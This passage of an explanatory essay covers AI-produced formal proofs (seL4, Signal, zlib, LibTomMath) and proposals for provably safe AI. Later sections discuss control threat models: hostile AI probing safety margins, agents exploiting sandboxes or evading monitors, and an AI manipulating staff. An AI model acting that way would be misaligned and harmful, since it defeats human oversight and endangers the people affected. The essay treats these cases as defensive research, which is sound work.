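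The seL4 team proved that the kernel's C code behaves according to a detailed specification. A no-crash theorem usually covers much less of what a program is supposed to do, so Anthropic and Theorem did not do the equivalent of seL4 hundreds of times over. However, the 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the C compiler was correct, and the new proofs don't.

The project also included some proofs of fuller correctness. Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, and used Verus to prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard version of Python, behaves. Because that proof can't show that the description is right about the real CPython, the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter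 and CPython. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

### The Signal proof

A protocol such as Signal's is a set of rules for exchanging keys and encrypted messages. Cryptographers can prove that the rules are secure, but a programmer implementing them may still forget a check or use the wrong key. Google DeepMind therefore applied its AlphaProof Code agents to the compiled program. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* over three million lines of Lean proof that reach down to machine instructions. Press reports give totals of more than six million.

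*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the project took four weeks, and DeepMind says that such work used to take expert teams years. Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents produced the proofs. People reviewed the specification, where their time matters most, and had to review only about 1% of the codebase. Signal employees gave feedback on the method.

The researchers tested the system by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure. It also shows that the specification was strict enough to rule out these two bugs, though that is a small sample and the researchers knew about both in advance.

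According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the Signal proof covers a small test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. It doesn't cover all of libsignal, the library that contains Signal's protocol code, or the whole app.

The proof also assumes that the cryptography is perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. This lets the agents concentrate on how the program uses encryption, but the theorem doesn't cover mathematical weaknesses in a cipher or a thief reading messages on an unlocked phone. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026) notes that DeepMind has put the proof files on GitHub, so other researchers can examine the assumptions.

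### Using the old program as the specification

Harmonic now sells Aristotle, its system that did well on olympiad problems, as a tool for checking C programs and chip designs written in Verilog. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle*, a conventional, non-AI compiler translates the code into Lean. Users can state a property as an assertion or describe it in English and have the AI write the theorem. For each property, Aristotle returns a proof with a list of its assumptions, a counterexample that the user can run, or a report that it couldn't determine whether the property holds.

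In one case, Aristotle worked on LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The new version is 31–38% faster, and Harmonic proved that it meets the same specification as the original. Fonseca describes the result as a proof that the two versions are equivalent. For arithmetic, the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. A multiplication has only one correct answer, so two programs that meet a full specification of multiplication must agree.

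Equivalence proofs are attractive because they largely avoid the problem of writing a specification. If people are happy with the old program, it can serve as the definition of what the new one should do. But a faithful replacement also keeps any unnoticed bugs in the original.

EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) describes the same idea applied to hardware at the DIII-D National Fusion Facility. Aristotle recreated a C program from a research paper and a 254-word prompt, then wrote a Verilog version for faster hardware and proved that the two versions agree bit for bit. This took four hours. The proof doesn't show that the C program correctly implements the paper, so an engineer would still have to check that. Aristotle also found several rare errors in Verilog that the facility was already using.

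### How verified software still goes wrong

Bugs have already turned up in the trusted base. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib written in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The program could be vulnerable even if the theorem about zlib was correct, because the proof assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

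Specifications can contain errors too. In February 2026 the cryptography company Cryspen wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software replied with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which reported two bugs in Cryspen's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers, and a third in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. The two firms were in a bitter public dispute, so this is not a neutral review, but the reported errors are in published code that anyone can check.

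Another common gap is between the real program and the version that someone has proved correct. Andrews and Zhang faced this gap with Python, which has no precise definition apart from what CPython does. *Formalizing CPython* (2026) describes how Claude agents copied CPython functions line by line into Lean, then tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The copies cover 16% of CPython so far. The theorems are about the copies, so they apply to the real program only as far as the copies are accurate. The work still led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

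Sometimes developers can close this gap later. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on the rules for reserve balances in Monad, a blockchain. The developers started with only a written proposal, wrote proofs about a mathematical model of the rules, and found a design bug within weeks. Later they proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model.

Proofs about machine code remove some of these dependencies, but they need accurate models of processors. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by AI, relies on specifications for each cryptographic algorithm and for six families of processor instructions. Its developers prove that the code computes the right result and that its running time doesn't depend on secret data, which an attacker could otherwise infer by timing the code. An error in a processor model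 could undermine both proofs.

### Is verification mainstream yet?

Two leading AI companies have applied formal verification to widely used software within a month of each other, and investors are also interested. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports a $70 million first funding round for a company founded the same year.

But customers learn very little from the label "formally verified" unless the seller also names the property and the trusted base. For one of Anthropic's libraries, an honest label would be something like: "This RISC-V version, when called as its fuzz test calls it, exits normally on every input under 64 MB, provided that our models of the processor and Linux are correct." That guarantee is valuable, but it is much easier to misuse when shortened to "formally verified." If verification spreads mainly as a label, more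 software will carry the label without customers knowing what it guarantees.

Demonstrations by AI laboratories and specialist firms don't measure adoption of formal verification. Better measures would be the share of ordinary software projects that run a proof checker on every change, or the share of customers who require proofs when they buy software.

Harmonic has sold Aristotle as a self-service product since 27 October, so a team can try it without hiring a consultant. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) describes formal methods as increasingly common in audits, although the company sells audits itself.

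Programming-language specialists tend to describe the change as still to come. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) advises people who might create one. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) writes that Verus and Lean "seem poised to catch on".

Crichton's own experiment closely resembles the workflow Kleppmann predicted. Crichton, who knows Rust well but had little experience with Verus, built a verified bitset, a compact way to store a set of small numbers, in both Verus and Lean. Crichton wrote most of the specifications by hand, with a little help from AI, and left much of the proof writing to AI. A bitset is an easy case, though, because everyone agrees on how a set should behave.

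## Proposals to prove that AI systems are safe

Some researchers want mathematical proofs that AI systems are safe, even systems far more capable than people. Few people would agree on a precise definition of a safe AI system, though most programmers could agree on a specification for a set. The two main proposals date from 2023 and 2024, before Kleppmann's post, which deals with ordinary programs and doesn't discuss AI safety. In both proposals, as in his post, AI is expected to write the proofs.

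### Machines that won't run code without a proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful AI should run only as "proof-carrying code", which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. Such a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

Secure hardware would enforce the rule. Graphics processors, which run most AI, would run only programs with a valid proof, and DNA synthesisers and drones would also require one to operate. Anyone who wanted to design and spread a virus with AI would then have to get past the design software, the data centre, the synthesiser and the drones. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them. Chips could also require a steady supply of short-lived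 cryptographic tokens from a regulator, who could shut them down by withholding the tokens.

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to write the proofs because finding a proof means searching an enormous number of possibilities, while checking one is easy. They cite a proof checker with only 300 lines of Python. Splitting up a problem makes the search much easier. If a proof is a string of 40 binary symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates, but two separate proofs of 20 symbols have only about 2.1 million between them. People would keep control of the specification, with AI's help, and AI would not be allowed to write the checker, so it wouldn't matter whether the AI that wrote a proof was friendly or hostile.

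This plan relies on the checker even more than Kleppmann's does, because Tegmark and Omohundro want protection from a superintelligent adversary, while he mainly worries about models that make mistakes. The bug that let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture through Lean's kernel in July 2026 would have been far more serious if chips had been using that kernel to decide what to run.

Tegmark and Omohundro also predict that powerful AI systems in this scheme generally won't be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. They call this prediction controversial. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of performance, because they think the great strength of neural networks is learning rather than running what they have learned. Three years later, the leading AI systems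 are still neural networks.

The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The paper argues that because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful hostile AI may find a way to do so. That is right in principle, since one could prove a true property by checking every state. But such a proof might be far too long for anyone to produce. A system may therefore be safe even if nobody has found a proof, and an attacker's search for a violation may be just as hopeless.

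### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offer a more flexible scheme. Their co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI system has a world model (a mathematical description of how its actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can take the form

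*P*ₘ(*π* satisfies *S*) ≥ 1 − *ε*, for every *m* in *W*

where *π* is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed and done so far. *S* is the specification, *W* is the world model, and *ε* is the largest acceptable probability of failure. *W* can contain many possible models *m*, because some uncertainties don't come with known probabilities. If engineers know only that a power line fails in somewhere between 0.1% and 0.5% of storms, the guarantee has to hold for every rate in that range.

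Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The levels for world models run from 0, where there is no model, to 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world, so no model is needed. Level 1 is a machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

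Specifications are rated from 0 to 7. A natural-language rule that an AI interprets is level 2, and a handwritten formal rule about one limited property is level 3. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. Verifiers are rated on a scale that goes up to 10. Ordinary tests rank near the bottom and fuzzing in the middle. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which includes proofs that failure is impossible within the model. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8 for strong guarantees, and they see little need for people who trust the checker to read a formal proof.

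Their examples range from translating C into Rust to stabilising the climate. In the translation example, the two programs must behave equivalently and the new one must lack certain security holes. The "world model" is little more than a statement of which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Kleppmann predicts something very close to this example, so his proposal overlaps with the easier part of theirs.

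### How Britain's Safeguarded AI programme changed course

David "davidad" Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme for ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

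In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning and moved the money into verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that AI had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the project was meant to develop would probably soon arrive anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on AI that controls physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

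Davidad is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann runs the programme. In May 2026 Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised statement of the programme's aims, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed the programme under "Trust Everything, Everywhere" instead of "Mathematics for Safe AI". Theoretical work on world models and proofs about controllers continues. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA is currently inviting proposals from teams to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group will attack their software.

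ARIA says it is still as convinced of the programme's vision, although davidad's stated views on timing and priorities have changed. In the 2025 interview, davidad's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Davidad expected such work to have an effect sooner than work on physical systems. The programme set out to guarantee the behaviour of AI, and it is therefore now funding much the same kind of work that Kleppmann predicts.

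### A file parser and a power grid

Comparing a program that reads image files with an AI system that controls a power grid shows the difference in scope.

| | File parser | AI grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| What is the proof about? | One program on every input up to a certain size | The controller together with a model of the grid |
| Who can write the specification? | The library's maintainers | Engineers for technical limits, and society for the acceptable risk of blackouts |
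| What must be modelled? | The processor and operating system | Also generators, power lines, weather, demand, faults and attackers |
| What if the model is wrong? | The parser may crash or let an attacker in | The controller may cause a blackout |

In both cases, an AI can propose proofs and a simple checker can accept or reject them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the language model as a tireless but fallible source of candidates. For the parser, proposing and checking proofs is most of the work that remains once somebody has written the specification and a model of the processor. The Anthropic project showed that "never crash" is already a useful specification.

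The grid needs a different kind of proof. One standard method uses a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far a system is from its target. If the number shrinks at every step, the system settles down. Suppose *x* is how far the grid's frequency is from 50 hertz. In a much simplified model, the controller corrects the error once a second, and the next error is

*x*′ = (1 − 0.5*b*)*x*

where *b* measures how strongly the grid responds. Suppose engineers believe that *b* is always between 0.5 and 3. Then the factor in brackets lies between −0.5 and 0.75. The Lyapunov function *V* = *x*² therefore falls to at most 0.75² = 56% of its previous value every second, so the grid is stable for every *b* in the range.

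If several large generators disconnect and *b* rises to 5, the factor becomes −1.5. An error of 0.1 hertz becomes −0.15, then 0.225, and the controller makes each swing larger than the last. The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't apply to the grid the controller is now running.

Ammann warns that it may not be tractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a real grid stable. The programme is instead interested in neural certificates. A second neural network learns to act as something like a Lyapunov function, and a checker then confirms that it has the necessary properties. Kleppmann proposes the same division of labour between AI and a checker.

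Better proof-writing AI could therefore help a lot with the grid, but it can't determine whether *b* might reach 5. Engineers have to learn that from measurements, and the answer may change as people build wind farms or buy electric cars. Processor models can contain errors too, but manufacturers build chips to follow a published instruction set. It's also much easier to run a parser a million times and look for surprises than to experiment with a national grid.

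The specification is harder as well. Engineers can write down limits for frequency and voltage. But when power runs short, a controller may have to choose which areas to disconnect, and a formula for that choice has to weigh hospitals against factories and homes. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally decide collectively which risks are acceptable. Even a perfect prover can't determine which option people should choose, though AI can help them compare the options.

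Dalrymple and colleagues plan for models that fail. A monitor would check whether the world still matches the model and, if it doesn't, hand control to a simpler backup system, because just switching off a grid controller could be dangerous. This would help in the example if the monitor detected the change in *b* quickly enough. But the backup also needs a proof, based on a model that still holds in the emergency.

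### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing Python programs, criticises both papers in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. One complaint is that even a small AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Proofs that treat computer arithmetic as exact would be simpler but irrelevant to the real model. For example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ equals 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

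Neither proposal depends on a proof about all those parameters. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues would also allow a verifier to check each output, so a network that nobody understands could suggest a plan for the grid and the verifier could reject it. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, people will keep using networks. Checking outputs is the more promising approach, but it works only as well as the world model that predicts each output's effects.

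Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model just moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them.

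They also reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the system provably meets its specification within the model for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most *δ* at each step. Then the probability of meeting the specification in reality is at least

(1 − *δ*)ⁿ

A controller that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 a year. If *δ* is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of a year without a violation is only 59%. If *δ* is one in a billion, it is 99.95%. So the guarantee depends heavily on *δ*, which no proof assistant can supply. Engineers would have to estimate it from experience, and an error rate of one in a billion is very hard to establish that way, especially for events that have never happened.

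They also reply that an AI powerful enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI might understand enough to carry out one harmful plan even if nobody can write a model that covers all such plans. Its knowledge might also be in a form that people can't read.

The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention an easier goal, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list of known sequences, this is mostly an ordinary software problem, but the proof would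 not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson compares guaranteed safe AI with the models that engineers use to estimate how much stress a bridge or building can take. He sees similarities but thinks the hope for very strong proofs goes far beyond current engineering practice. Dalrymple and colleagues also use bridges as an example, noting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This history is a good argument for better models, but it doesn't show that engineers need formal proofs. Engineers leave safety margins because their models are approximate, but a hostile AI, unlike a bridge, might search for gaps in those margins.

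Omohundro answered in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that past experience may be a poor guide, because adversaries will become much more powerful and AI much better at mathematics. He also wants engineers to design new systems that they can prove safe, instead of trying to verify existing ones. That would make many proofs easier, but engineers can't redesign the weather or the people who use electricity. Omohundro also concedes that the transition may involve great hardship and loss of life.

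Research on today's AI agents shows how far off such guarantees are. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that only runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works, has demonstrably reached everyday use. Monitoring gives guarantees for only one step or a few steps at a time. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safe completion of the task. This could happen if, for example, an agent cancels a customer's flight and a monitor then blocks the purchase of a replacement.

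### Verified software as protection against AI

A middle position is to use proofs about ordinary software to help keep AI safe. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda. It points out that AI agents may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on and may act in ways that people can't fully monitor.

Suppose an AI agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer. The operating system's kernel decides which memory and files the agent can use. A useful theorem would be:

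for every program *p* that runs in the sandbox, *p* never reads or changes anything outside it without permission.

An AI agent is one possible *p*. The theorem covers anything a program could do, so nobody has to understand the agent's neural network, define harm or predict what the agent will try. The proof is about the kernel, so it is the kind of work Kleppmann expects to become cheap. Verified compilers help by ensuring that the kernel that runs is the one somebody proved correct.

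There is some evidence that this works against human attackers. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme. Its verified components, including seL4, held up when expert teams attacked real systems, among them a manned helicopter. However, the sandbox theorem doesn't cover the permissions people give an agent. An AI that is allowed to send email could still persuade an employee to do something harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

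The size of real systems is another difficulty. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests, from limited data, that the work needed to prove a program correct grows with the square of its length. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and Linux about 40 million, or 4,000 times as many. Even if seL4 could be verified again in eight person-years, Linux would by this rule take 8 × 4,000², or 128 million person-years. The essay predicted that AI would speed up such work by only three to ten times over the next few years. The 2026 projects suggest that this was too cautious, although most of their theorems cover much less than seL4's. A small kernel or firewall is still a far more realistic target than all of Linux.

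Verified software also has to be used. The same essay gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections. Its developers worked on it for ten years, but companies would have to rewrite their applications to switch to it from the popular OpenSSL, which works differently. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* adds that some industries are slow to update anything. Makers of medical devices, for example, have to follow strict rules on software changes. A proof is especially valuable before such a device goes on sale, because fixing a bug afterwards may take months.

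Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Even if researchers build only tools that answer questions, somebody can connect such a tool to a robot and repeatedly ask it what the robot should do next. A verified kernel would still limit which files and devices that system could reach, but it couldn't check whether the instructions sent to the robot were safe.
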